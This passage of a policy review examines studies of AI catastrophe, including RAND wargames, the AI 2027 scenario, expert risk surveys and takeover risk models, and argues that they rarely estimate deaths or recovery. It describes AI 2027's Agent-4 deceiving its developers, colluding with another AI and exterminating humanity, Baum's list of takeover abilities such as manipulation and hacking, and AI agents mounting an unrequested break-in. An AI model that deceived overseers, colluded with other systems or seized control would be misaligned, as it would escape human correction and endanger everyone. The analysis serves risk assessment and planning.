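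The players also recognized that their emergency measures would have serious social and economic side effects. They asked for estimates of those effects, which amounts to asking for consequence analysis, and for shutdown plans that would avoid catastrophic harm to residents. Gruetzemacher's rule for drastic containment measures would need the same estimates, because it compares the damage from an incident with the damage from stopping it.

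Players discussed the public in two sessions, mainly as people the government would have to keep calm or direct. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying robots and other machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. The players agreed that the government needed a messaging plan but did not agree on what it should tell people to do.

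The guest list may have influenced the discussion. RAND invited people from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues' list does not mention the Department of Health and Human Services or FEMA, whose officials might have raised hospital capacity sooner. RAND initiated the project itself and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so no government client imposed the discussion's emphasis.

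A two-hour exercise need not produce a casualty estimate. Smith and colleagues use games to explore how a poorly understood problem fits together, and a discussion among national security officials is a bad way to calculate deaths. But the organizers could supply the numbers, as NASA and FEMA did in their 2024 asteroid exercise. RAND could add a third turn to Robot Insurgency, set three months later, with assumptions about which regions have electricity and how much food remains, and have the players decide who gets the backup systems.

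Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with changes. Some versions may let players trace the attack quickly or assume that the country has invested in protecting its infrastructure. Comparing these runs could show which capabilities change the advice officials give. To find out which capabilities would save the most lives, someone would have to model the damage with and without each one.

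### A pandemic that starts by accident

Pandemics unfold more slowly than cyberattacks, so a pandemic scenario has more reason to include the months that follow. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a scenario called Viral Uplift, with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, and it causes a global pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons.

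RAND's summary does not include a death toll, the length of the pandemic or the point at which play ends. The issues that shaped the players' advice mostly concerned mechanism and policy. The players debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also discussed what should trigger escalation or deterrence, and how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress.

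The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would help after a release as well as before one, because an outbreak is easier to contain when doctors notice it early. The summary's other examples, monitoring the spread of biological weapons and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence, would help stop the next attacker but would not supply ventilators or keep supermarkets open while their staff were ill.

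The scenario probably includes a race for weapons because it turns an epidemic into a problem for national security officials. The race also divides the players' attention. An official worried that a hostile state is about to copy the virus has good reason to discuss deterrence before hospital staffing, even if more people will die for lack of nurses.

### A suspected loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology held a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an ambiguous intelligence report about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab, followed by signs of foreign interference and vulnerable infrastructure, and then hints that China may have achieved AGI. Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and some played China, which nobody does in RAND's Robot Insurgency.

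The participants had to decide whether to believe the intelligence, how to contain the system, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed. The published account mentions no deaths or damage. They had no aftermath to manage, because the crisis was largely uncertainty about whether anything had happened. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such contingencies and doubted that anyone could write one covering them all.

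### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a written scenario, so it had no two-hour limit. It appeared the same month as the Institute's simulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that makes forecasts about AI. He and his co-authors prepared partly by running about 25 tabletop exercises, then wrote a detailed narrative that begins in 2025 and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

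OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its research, and each generation helps build the next. China steals one of the models and tries to catch up. In 2027 the company's researchers find evidence that their most advanced system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them and pursuing goals of its own. A small committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it while China is close behind, and the story splits in two.

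In the "race" ending, the committee keeps going. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor gains the trust of the government and the public. The Chinese system is also misaligned. The two systems negotiate what looks like a peace treaty and jointly build a new system that serves them both. Robots and factories multiply until the AI no longer needs people. In mid-2030 it releases about a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread without symptoms until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray.

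Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few who survive, such as people in bunkers and on submarines. AI 2027 does not give a death toll, but it would be the world's entire population.

AI 2027 continues to 2035, about five years past the catastrophe, which is much further than RAND's Robot Insurgency goes. It gives no account of human survivors because by then there are none. Instead, it describes robots spreading through the solar system and data centers and laboratories covering the earth. The AI has kept scans of the victims' brains and created human-like creatures that spend their days approving of its work.

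In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers shut it down and build systems whose reasoning they can follow. The United States reaches a genuine settlement with China, and people prosper and begin to settle other planets. Nobody dies in a mass attack, although a very small group holds an alarming amount of power. AI 2027 does not endorse this ending's choices as a plan.

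A planner would need a case between the two, in which an AI system kills 50 million people, engineers stop it and the survivors have to live with the damage. Kokotajlo and his colleagues omit this case because they assume that a superintelligent system would wait until it was sure to win, which would make a survivable attack unlikely. But such a system might behave differently, and the survivable case is the one in which preparation could help.

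*AI 2027* also offers very little analysis of how the last survivors die. Its drones kill the isolated communities that RAND's 2025 extinction study treated as the main obstacle to extinction by a pathogen. The scenario deals more carefully with the AI's dependence on human workers, because a robot economy is already in place when the attack begins, so the power stations no longer need people.

### Five supplements, none on casualties

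The authors published five research supplements to support the narrative:

| Supplement | Main question |
|---|---|
| Timelines | When will AI systems match the best human programmers? |
| Takeoff | How quickly would progress then lead to superintelligence? |
| Compute | How much computing power will AI companies have, and how will they use it? |
| AI goals | What would advanced systems end up wanting? |
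| Security | How well can companies protect their models from theft? |

All five supplements concern the period before the catastrophe. The one on goals comes closest to the consequences, because whether an AI system wants people alive affects how many it kills. But none of the five estimates deaths or models how a pathogen would spread, what share of people it would miss, or how long drones would need to find those people. The takeoff supplement does put numbers on events with no precedent, by estimating the time between successive levels of AI ability.

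This division of effort is reasonable for people who want to warn governments in time. Many readers in 2025 doubted that AI could become so capable within a few years, while far fewer would have disputed that a superintelligent system with biological weapons could kill a great many people. The supplements address the first claim. But a government that accepted the warning would still know almost nothing about what to store or whom to protect.

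### Grading the forecast

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be roughly on track.

At 65 percent of the predicted pace, a year of progress in AI 2027 takes about 18 months. If the whole scenario slowed by the same proportion, the attack would move from mid-2030 to early 2033. The delay would not be proportional in AI 2027's own model, where progress accelerates once AI systems do most of the research. Either way, the slower pace changes the date of the attack but not the number of deaths.

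Only some parts of the scenario can be graded. Benchmark scores, company revenues and computing power are public or fairly easy to estimate, but an AI system's goals are much harder to observe. The later events depend on a choice between two branches. At most one of them could come true, and no one would survive the fatal one to grade it. A good score for 2025 is some evidence that the authors understand the pace of AI development, but very weak evidence about whether a disease could infect almost everyone without symptoms.

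Cold War casualty estimates were never tested against events either, because the war they described did not happen. But the analysts had stated their assumptions, so anyone who doubted one could change it and recalculate the deaths. Readers of *AI 2027* can do the same with its timelines, because the supplements state the assumptions, but not with its deaths, which appear only in the narrative.

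## Expert surveys and risk models of AI catastrophe

The largest set of numerical estimates of AI catastrophes comes from a survey. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 risks would do by late 2030. They wanted to rank the risks, which few earlier studies had done. They cite the International AI Safety Report, including its 2026 edition, as a catalog of threats ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control.

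### Three rounds, 272 experts

The survey is a *Delphi study*, which polls experts in repeated rounds. Participants gave ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw how the others had answered, read their reasons without names attached, and could revise their own ratings. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous colleagues, and repetition clears up disagreements caused only by misunderstanding a question.

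The panel came from 37 countries, and 214 members finished all three rounds. To qualify, a person needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. About 79 percent came from North America or Europe, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Members rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the figures. Some members had volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, especially about the risk they study. Subject experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Still, the study is a large improvement on the informal poll in the Gladstone report.

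### What the scale calls catastrophic

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. One, for instance, gave discrimination by AI systems a 70 percent chance of doing "substantial" harm and a 30 percent chance of doing "severe" harm. The scale defines each level separately for ten areas of harm, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, lists as physical harm, infrastructure, property, finance, the environment, malicious content, unequal treatment, rights, democracy and privacy. Three of them look like this:

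| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Brief local outage | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | A city loses power | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services, or hospitals can't function | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Several cities lose power, or a country loses the internet | $100 million to $10 billion |
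| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Several countries lose power | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

The columns don't always agree. The Teton flood killed eleven people and did up to $2 billion of damage, so it would be substantial by deaths and severe by cost. The cost levels also leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, where the NotPetya malware would fall. Saeri and colleagues knowingly created this gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion and left the level below unchanged to avoid adding a sixth level. Six experts had used the $10 billion threshold in a pilot test, and it turned out to be too low because cybercrime already costs more than that every year.

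Saeri and colleagues don't claim that a million deaths and $100 billion are equivalent, which would value a life at $100,000. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover, which also counts as catastrophic, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

### More than 5 percent for every risk

The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as before without adding protections specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity, plus AI misalignment:

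| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | About 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10 percent, but all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The risk in the last row of the table is the closest to loss of control, and the experts disagreed about it more than about most of the others. Some thought AI systems had no goals of their own. Another expert expected that by 2030 such systems could complete 40 to 80 hours of engineering work unaided and mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure.

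Saeri and colleagues describe all these figures as summaries of belief and warn against reading them as measured frequencies. An average of 10 percent could mean that everyone said 10 percent, or that half the panel said 20 percent and the other half said zero. The range they give for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows only how much the average might have moved with a different group of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

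It is tempting to combine the 24 figures. If each risk independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71 percent

But the risks are not independent, and MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warn against adding up their probabilities. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so two of the 24 probabilities would partly cover the same event. If every catastrophe involved the same risk, and that risk had a probability of 12 percent, the overall probability of catastrophe would be only 12 percent.

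The claim about all 24 risks is also weakened because one of them, harm to AI systems themselves, fits none of the ten areas of harm. Saeri and colleagues told the panel to adapt the human rights column for it, which several members said they found difficult. For this reason, the researchers left that risk out of their charts, but they still counted it in the total of 24.

Forecasters have given much lower probabilities for a much higher threshold. In a large forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths, the estimates for AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Both sets of figures could be right, because a disaster that killed 5 million people would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. Saeri and colleagues find closer agreement, within a factor of ten, with a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. That question asks about 1,000 deaths or $200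 billion in losses, so its death threshold is far lower than theirs and its financial threshold is higher.

The researchers conclude that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks, including the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dam safety. At the average failure rate mentioned earlier, an American dam has about a 0.24 percent chance of failing in five years, so the risk from AI would be worrying even if the 10 percent figure were heavily inflated. Dam engineers, however, can also estimate how many people would drown if a dam failed.

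### Why "more than a million dead" is not a death toll

The survey's figures answer a question about probability. Let D be the number of deaths and L the financial loss, and let O mean that an event reaches the top level in any of the other eight areas. The panel estimated

p = P(D > 10⁶ or L > 10¹¹ or O)

A Cold War casualty model worked out D itself:

D = Σᵢ nᵢfᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of people in zone i and fᵢ is the share of them who die, given the blast, the fallout and their shelter. The survey has no such parts for a reader to adjust. An expert could have pictured 1.1 million deaths, or the whole human race, or a stock market crash that killed nobody, and entered the same number each time.

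The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That estimate is consistent with about 210,000 expected deaths, if such a catastrophe would kill just over a million people, and with about 1.7 billion, if it would kill all 8 billion. Expected deaths could also be lower than 210,000, because an event can count as a catastrophe based on financial losses alone.

The top level also omits most of the distinctions that Cold War analysts cared about. All seven rows of Kahn's table, from 2 million dead to 160 million, would count as catastrophic, as would almost every outcome in the Office of Technology Assessment's cases except the less deadly versions of the attack on a single city. The survey can therefore miss the benefit of measures that save lives without preventing the disaster. If food stocks and shelters cut the deaths in a catastrophe from 40 million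 to 20 million, the event would still be catastrophic and its probability would be the same.

The average severity scores have a similar problem. The levels are not evenly spaced, since level 3 (substantial) ends at 99 casualties and level 4 (severe) reaches a million deaths. The score of 3.49 out of 5 for dangerous capabilities therefore should not be read as about halfway between substantial and severe harm. A risk certain to do substantial harm would also score the same, 3, as one with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by damage for the same reason.

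The scale also mostly leaves out duration. Its environment category includes long-term or irreversible effects, and its democracy category includes a lasting authoritarian regime. But it defines an infrastructure catastrophe as several countries losing power and doesn't specify whether the outage lasts an hour or a year, a difference that would matter a great deal to planners.

Despite these limits, the scale is reasonable for its purpose. People can't give a meaningful probability for "something terrible", and a threshold lets hundreds of them answer roughly the same question about very different dangers. Saeri and colleagues wanted to know which risks deserve attention first, and they recommend a separate study to improve the scale.

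The vulnerability ratings come closer to showing who would be hurt. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. They rated agriculture, which shares a category with manufacturing, mining and construction, fairly low because it uses less AI. AI use is a reasonable guide to where harm would begin, but after a long blackout the food supply could matter more than banking. The survey also puts power companies in the same category as shops, warehouses and transport, so readers can't use its ratings to compare a grid failure with a failure of supermarkets.

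### RAND's survey on laws and policies

RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a smaller Delphi study with a different aim. In January and February 2025, the study polled 24 American experts on AI technology and policy. Over three rounds, they rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures for desirability and feasibility. They were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the last round they had become more skeptical about feasibility.

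The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. The larger survey's panel, by contrast, assigned governments and regulators some of the highest responsibility for reducing the risks, though a person can think that a government ought to act and still doubt that it will.

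RAND's summary lists cyberattacks, misuse of biological weapons and loss of human control as examples of catastrophic harm, but it sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage. That could affect the ratings, because an expert who would reject mandatory audits to prevent a $2 billion cyberattack might accept them to prevent an engineered pandemic.

Romanosky and colleagues also asked only which measures would encourage AI developers to make a catastrophe less probable. The question left out measures that could save lives in a catastrophe without making one less probable, such as a law requiring hospitals to keep more fuel for their generators.

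### Baum's model of a takeover

Surveys collect probabilities without showing how experts arrived at them. A risk model breaks the catastrophe into steps that readers can dispute individually. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024, *Risk Analysis*) presents a risk model for the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It was published when GPT-4 was among the most capable models.

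Baum splits a takeover catastrophe into two parts. In part A, one or more AI systems take control of the world, and people can no longer shut them down. In part B, the systems use that control in a way that leads to catastrophe, which could mean extinction, a large fall in population, much worse living conditions or a great deal of suffering. He then lists six abilities that a system might need for a takeover:

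- improving its own intelligence
- planning strategically against opposition
- manipulating people
- hacking
- developing new technology
- producing economic value

The seventh item on his list is a dangerous goal. His formula is

R = P_T(C₁, …, C₆) × P_K(C₇)

where P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, given the six abilities. P_K is the probability that it would then do so and cause a catastrophe, given its goals. If P_T were 1 percent and P_K were 50 percent, R would be 0.5 percent. Those numbers are only an illustration, as Baum thought the theory too uncertain to support a full calculation.

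R is a probability, and the formula has no term for damage. To estimate expected deaths, an analyst would have to multiply R by the average number of deaths in a takeover catastrophe, which Baum doesn't estimate. His definition covers outcomes as different as extinction and a world where people survive in misery, and P_K doesn't distinguish between them.

He says he made this choice because space was limited, public debate was mostly about part A, and what a system would do with control matters only if it can take control. This is a good argument for studying takeover first, but a less convincing one for stopping there, because how much effort to put into preventing a takeover depends partly on what would follow it.

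One of Baum's scenarios begins to describe life under a catastrophe. People gradually let AI systems run more of the economy, until they can't remove the automation "without significant systems failures and suffering". Human oversight then lapses, the systems behave more and more erratically, and people lose access to the resources they need to survive. The scenario ends there, without covering how quickly food would run out, for whom, or whether anyone could farm without the machines.

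Baum judged that the models of the time had a low, "perhaps very low", chance of being able to take over. His evidence is now out of date. GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed, which he took as a sign of poor planning. He also found that people were using language models as hacking tools, but that the models seemed to need further abilities before they could carry out operations by themselves. In the Hugging Face attack two years later, AI agents organized and carried out a break-in that nobody had asked for. The attack fell far short of a takeover, but it is the kind of change Baum recommended watching for and answering with stricter measures.

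### From hazard to consequence

Baum's steps are abilities that a system must have. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses steps in time. The method, called *risk pathway modeling*, traces a danger from its source to the harm it does. Chin starts each chain with a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, which leads to an event and then to a consequence:

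| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | A model able to help with such weapons | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and loss of life |
| Cyberattack | A model with offensive cyber skills | An attack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI system | The system creates biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
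| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labor | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Data centers that use a lot of energy | Greater use of carbon-intensive power | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical conflict | An unstable international situation | Almost anything | War |

Every chain ends with its consequence. A chain that leads to extinction has to end there, and Chin's extinction scenario closely resembles the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. In most of the other chains people survive, and further links would be easy to add. After mass injury, for example, hospitals would fill up and some of their staff would fall ill, so patients with unrelated conditions would die too.

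Chin states that the work assigns no probability or severity to any of the six risks. It aims to show where people could intervene, and some of the suggested interventions come late in the chain of events. Governments could limit the damage from a cyberattack, make a pandemic less severe, or, after a gradual loss of control, make sure that people without jobs could still afford to live. These measures address the aftermath, but without quantities the chain can't be used to estimate the resources they would require.

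Chin also sorts risks by whether their effects are first-order or second-order, and notes that researchers often neglect second-order effects. If AI caused mass unemployment, the political breakdown that followed would be a second-order effect. Much of what the Office of Technology Assessment expected survivors to face would also be second-order. But Chin applies the label only to geopolitical conflict. Chin classes a biological attack as first-order and describes its reach as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. This is hard to accept for an epidemic, which would spread to people with no connection to the attack.

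Chin pairs each chain with a historical precedent that continues past the point where the chain ends. For gradual loss of control, the precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from American stock prices. Prices rebounded within half an hour and nobody died, but a loss of that size is well above the Delphi survey's threshold for a financial catastrophe. For sudden loss of control, the precedent is the 1973 military coup in Chile. Soldiers took power in a day, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands. The death toll alone would not place the coup at the survey's top level.

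## Why the AI studies stop early, and the damage models they could use

Few authors explain why they leave out casualties and recovery. Willis and colleagues at RAND marked recovery measures for AI "not applicable" because of the many undefined pathways, and Drexel and Withers of CNAS wrote that the impacts were hard to predict. Readers have to infer any other explanations from who paid for the studies, what the authors wrote about instead, and how analysts of other dangers have handled the same problems.

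### Missing data and too many pathways

Cold War analysts knew from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and years of weapons tests what a given blast does to a house at a given distance. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI, and Stix and colleagues could estimate the cost of only 12 of their 40 loss-of-control scenarios.

A lack of data explains why the AI studies omit death tolls better than it explains why they omit recovery times. Cold War analysts estimated how a country would recover from nuclear war even though no test had shown this, and many of their estimates were unreliable. An AI system would also do much of its damage by causing other events, such as a virus outbreak or a power failure, and researchers have measured the effects of both.

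The number of pathways is a difficulty for analysts of other weapons too. After the 2008 election, the National Defense University, which educates senior American officers, wrote a paper for the incoming administration. *Are We Prepared?* (National Defense University, 2009) covers four crises: a sudden spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, the collapse of a state that has weapons of mass destruction, a biological terror campaign, and a nuclear explosion in an American city. The paper calls the four "strictly illustrative, not comprehensive", and acknowledges that it leaves out smallpox and chemical attacks, among others. They were meant to give officials a baseline for working out what the government would need. The three example catastrophes in the CNAS primer could have served the same purpose.

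### A disputed danger

Another possible explanation is that AI researchers first had to show that the danger exists, whereas nobody in 1960 had to argue that a hydrogen bomb would work. This is an inference, but the researchers' choice of topics supports it. Harris and colleagues answered skeptics such as LeCun, Vermeer's team at RAND tested whether AI could cause extinction, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote five supplements about the period before the catastrophe.

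But the dispute can't be the whole explanation, because FAS and RAND's exercise designers assumed a disaster without arguing that it was likely, and they still didn't estimate the total deaths.

The studies may stop early partly because expertise is divided. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview, Jim Mitre says that technologists who worry about AI are "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many people in national security don't know where the technology is going. Mitre, who then directed RAND's division for global and emerging risks, had written a paper with the RAND engineer Joel Predd to give both groups a common starting point. The paper sets out five security problems that AGI would create, but doesn't predict when or whether AGI will arrive. A casualty estimate would also need epidemiologists and grid engineers, who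 know how the damage spreads.

### Clients and secrecy

Clients' interests may explain some of the gaps, but not all of them. The Gladstone report's emphasis fits a client concerned with nonproliferation, just as Cold War estimates of survivors suited civil defense officials. But one of the agencies that asked for RAND's 2024 assessment was FEMA, whose job is to help people after disasters.

Analysts who favor prevention can also plan for its failure. The National Defense University authors wanted prevention to be the "backbone" of American policy because nobody can watch every port and mile of coastline. But they expected it to fail sometimes, so they also wanted the government to be able to care for victims and restore essential services. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), RAND researchers propose making resilience, including the ability to recover, the central goal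 of AI policy.

Authors may also worry that a detailed damage study would help an attacker choose a target. This too is an inference, but the worry is reasonable. *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), a joint study by the London insurance market and the University of Cambridge, describes an imaginary cyberattack on the American power grid in which the attackers first consult power engineers to estimate how much disruption they can cause. A good published model would give attackers that estimate without the engineers' help.

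But the study also shows how to publish such a model with less risk. It describes the losses in detail but gives only "superficial details" of how the attackers get in. Instructions for entering a control room, which are part of mechanism analysis, are more dangerous than an estimate of how long the region would be without power. If secrecy were the main reason for the gap, the AI studies would probably include less about how attacks happen and more about what follows them.

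### Planning without waiting for certainty

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that officials should prepare for an AI crisis whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI. They begin with three events that upset a president's plans: the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind each event but mostly failed to plan for the hardest situations those forces might produce. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive. Since nobody can know exactly how it will develop, they want the government to identify practical steps it can take now.

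Their examples have the benefit of hindsight. Plenty of worrying trends never produce a crisis, and no government can plan for all of them. Governments could start with "no-regret" measures. Players in RAND's exercises identified some, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says researchers are looking for them too. More fuel for hospital generators would qualify, since it would also help after a hurricane. Chatham House, a London think tank, also favors starting early, because improvising a response during an AI crisis would probably take too long. It wants governments to have "off-the-shelf" tools ready before they agree on a comprehensive treaty.

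These arguments give good reason not to put off planning until experts agree about AI, but they don't lead directly to a casualty estimate. Chorev and Predd want Washington to prepare for policy tradeoffs and geopolitical shifts, and Chatham House's examples include a protocol for reporting threats. A government could do all this without knowing how much food to store.

Chorev now directs the division that Mitre ran. In the RAND interview *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), he says planners learn to think about second- and third-order consequences. He also says his division takes inspiration from RAND's early years, when the implications of nuclear weapons were still unclear. By 1958 RAND was studying shelters and economic recovery, so following that precedent fully would mean studying both for an AI catastrophe.

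### Fifteen disasters, each with a recovery time

Some of this work already exists for other disasters. In July 2004 the White House's Homeland Security Council issued fifteen planning scenarios so that federal, state and local officials could prepare for the same events. They include a nuclear explosion in a city, an anthrax attack, an influenza pandemic, a chlorine tank explosion, an earthquake, a hurricane and a cyberattack. Each scenario has a short summary that lists casualties, infrastructure damage, economic loss, recovery time and whether the event could happen in several places or more than once.

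For the influenza pandemic, the Council assumed 87,000 deaths, 300,000 people in the hospital, losses of $70 billion to $160 billion and a recovery lasting several months. That death toll now looks low, since COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and a pathogen designed with AI could be worse than either. A hospital planner can still start with 300,000 patients, work out how many more beds are needed, and repeat the calculation with a larger number.

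An analyst could adapt many of these scenarios to AI. For example, if AI made an anthrax attack easier to organize, the number of cities attacked might rise while the treatment each patient needed stayed the same. The Council's cyberattack scenario is less useful because it concerns the financial system and lists no direct casualties. An analyst studying a failure of the power supply would need another model.

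### A blackout across fifteen states

Lloyd's and the Cambridge researchers provided one eleven years later. In their scenario, hired hackers plant malware called Erebos in the control rooms of power plants, where it lies dormant for months. One day in July it disables the safety systems of 50 large generators and forces them out of step with the grid until they burn out. The blackout leaves 93 million people without power across fifteen states and Washington, D.C. About half the area has electricity again within three days, but parts of New York City wait two weeks.

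The study has three versions of the attack:

| | Standard | Longer outage | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time to restore 90 percent of power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| City-days without power | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Direct losses to businesses, households and the public sector | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Lost national output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |

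A *city-day* combines how many people lose power with how long they are without it. If u(t) is the share of the region without power at time t, measured in days, then the number of city-days is

D = ∫ u(t) dt

The standard attack is therefore equivalent to the whole region losing power for 3.78 days. The researchers assumed that work and consumption fall by half wherever the power is out. The region has 29.5 percent of the American population and a quarter of the year has about 91 days, so the national fall in each over that quarter is

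0.295 × 0.5 × 3.78 / 91 ≈ 0.61 percent

They entered these figures into a model of the American economy, along with a halt to the region's exports and a loss of confidence. In the model, output returned to its earlier level before the end of the third year. Longer outages cost more per city-day because the disruption spreads through supply chains and some businesses may move away. The cost per city-day was about $74 billion in the extreme version, compared with $64 billion in the standard one.

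The study describes how people would die but not how many. Heat would kill residents of nursing homes, backup generators would fail in hospitals, drivers would crash at dead traffic signals, and people would fall ill from spoiled food. Its estimates of insurance claims are detailed enough to include $63 million for canceled events and $465 million for household contents, mostly from fridges and freezers. This supports the idea that clients influence what analysts count, since insurers need to know what they would have to pay.

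A rough estimate of the deaths would not have been hard. About 8 in every 1,000 Americans die each year, so about 2,000 of the 93 million people in the region would die on an ordinary day. If the death rate rose by a quarter wherever the power was out, the number of additional deaths would be

2,000 × 0.25 × D

or about 1,900 in the standard version and 6,900 in the extreme one. The increase of a quarter is only an illustration, but a public health researcher could replace it with a figure from a real blackout.

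Data on cyberattacks were scarce, partly because companies had kept most attacks on industrial equipment secret, so the Cambridge researchers used records of ordinary power failures. They analyzed 1,102 American outages between 2002 and 2014 (*Business Blackout Appendix 2*, Lloyd's, 2015). They designed the three versions to be roughly as severe as the accidents or storms expected once in 50, 100 and 200 years. They also compared the modeled return of power with what happened in New York after the blackouts of 1965, 1977, 2003 and 2012 (slides from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2015).

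Some of the outage data are clearly wrong. One entry has thunderstorms removing 320,000 megawatts from a single region in July 2012, but two years later the combined peak demand of that region and its neighbor was only 194,000 megawatts. Errors like this probably inflated the 431,000-megawatt estimate of the largest loss to expect once in 200 years. Because the appendix prints the data, readers can find and correct the mistake, which they couldn't do with a phrase like "WMD-scale".

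### If the attacker is an AI still at large

Much of the blackout model would stay the same whoever caused the outage, but some of its most important inputs depend on what the attacker wants and whether the attack is over.

| Input | In the blackout study | With an AI system still at large |
|---|---|---|
| People and businesses in the region | 93 million people, 32 percent of national output | The same for the same region |
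| Loss of work and consumption | Half wherever the power is out | About the same at first |
| Repair of damaged generators | 3.5 to 5.5 months on average | The same, unless plants have to compete for parts |
| Area attacked | Two of the country's eight grid regions | Possibly the whole country |
| Generators open to attack | 10 to 20 percent | Possibly more |
| Number of attacks | One | Possibly many |
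| Reconnection | Slow until engineers understand the cause | Slower, or unsafe |

Reconnecting the generators matters most. In the scenario, operators shut down even undamaged generators because they don't know what destroyed the others. The damaged machines take months to repair, yet power returns within weeks, so the region must be relying mainly on generators that survived. An AI system that was still inside the control rooms could attack those generators as operators reconnected them. This doesn't happen in the scenario because the attackers stop. Investigators eventually trace the attackers' servers and find them abandoned, and engineers spend the following year removing the malware and repairing the damage.

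In the model, a second attack identical to the first would bring the total to 7.56 city-days, close to the 8.08 in the middle version, and the loss to about half a trillion dollars. This rough estimate assumes that people would react to the second blackout as they did to the first. They might well lose more confidence, because they would have reason to expect a third.

The motives of human attackers partly limit the area attacked. In the Lloyd's appendix, the attackers choose New York and Washington to cause serious disruption without starting an "all out war" with the United States. They also have limited resources. The researchers judged that such an attack would take a skilled team many months and cost several million dollars. A rogue AI system might not fear retaliation, and it could divide the work among many copies of itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together in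 a similar way, though against a much easier target.

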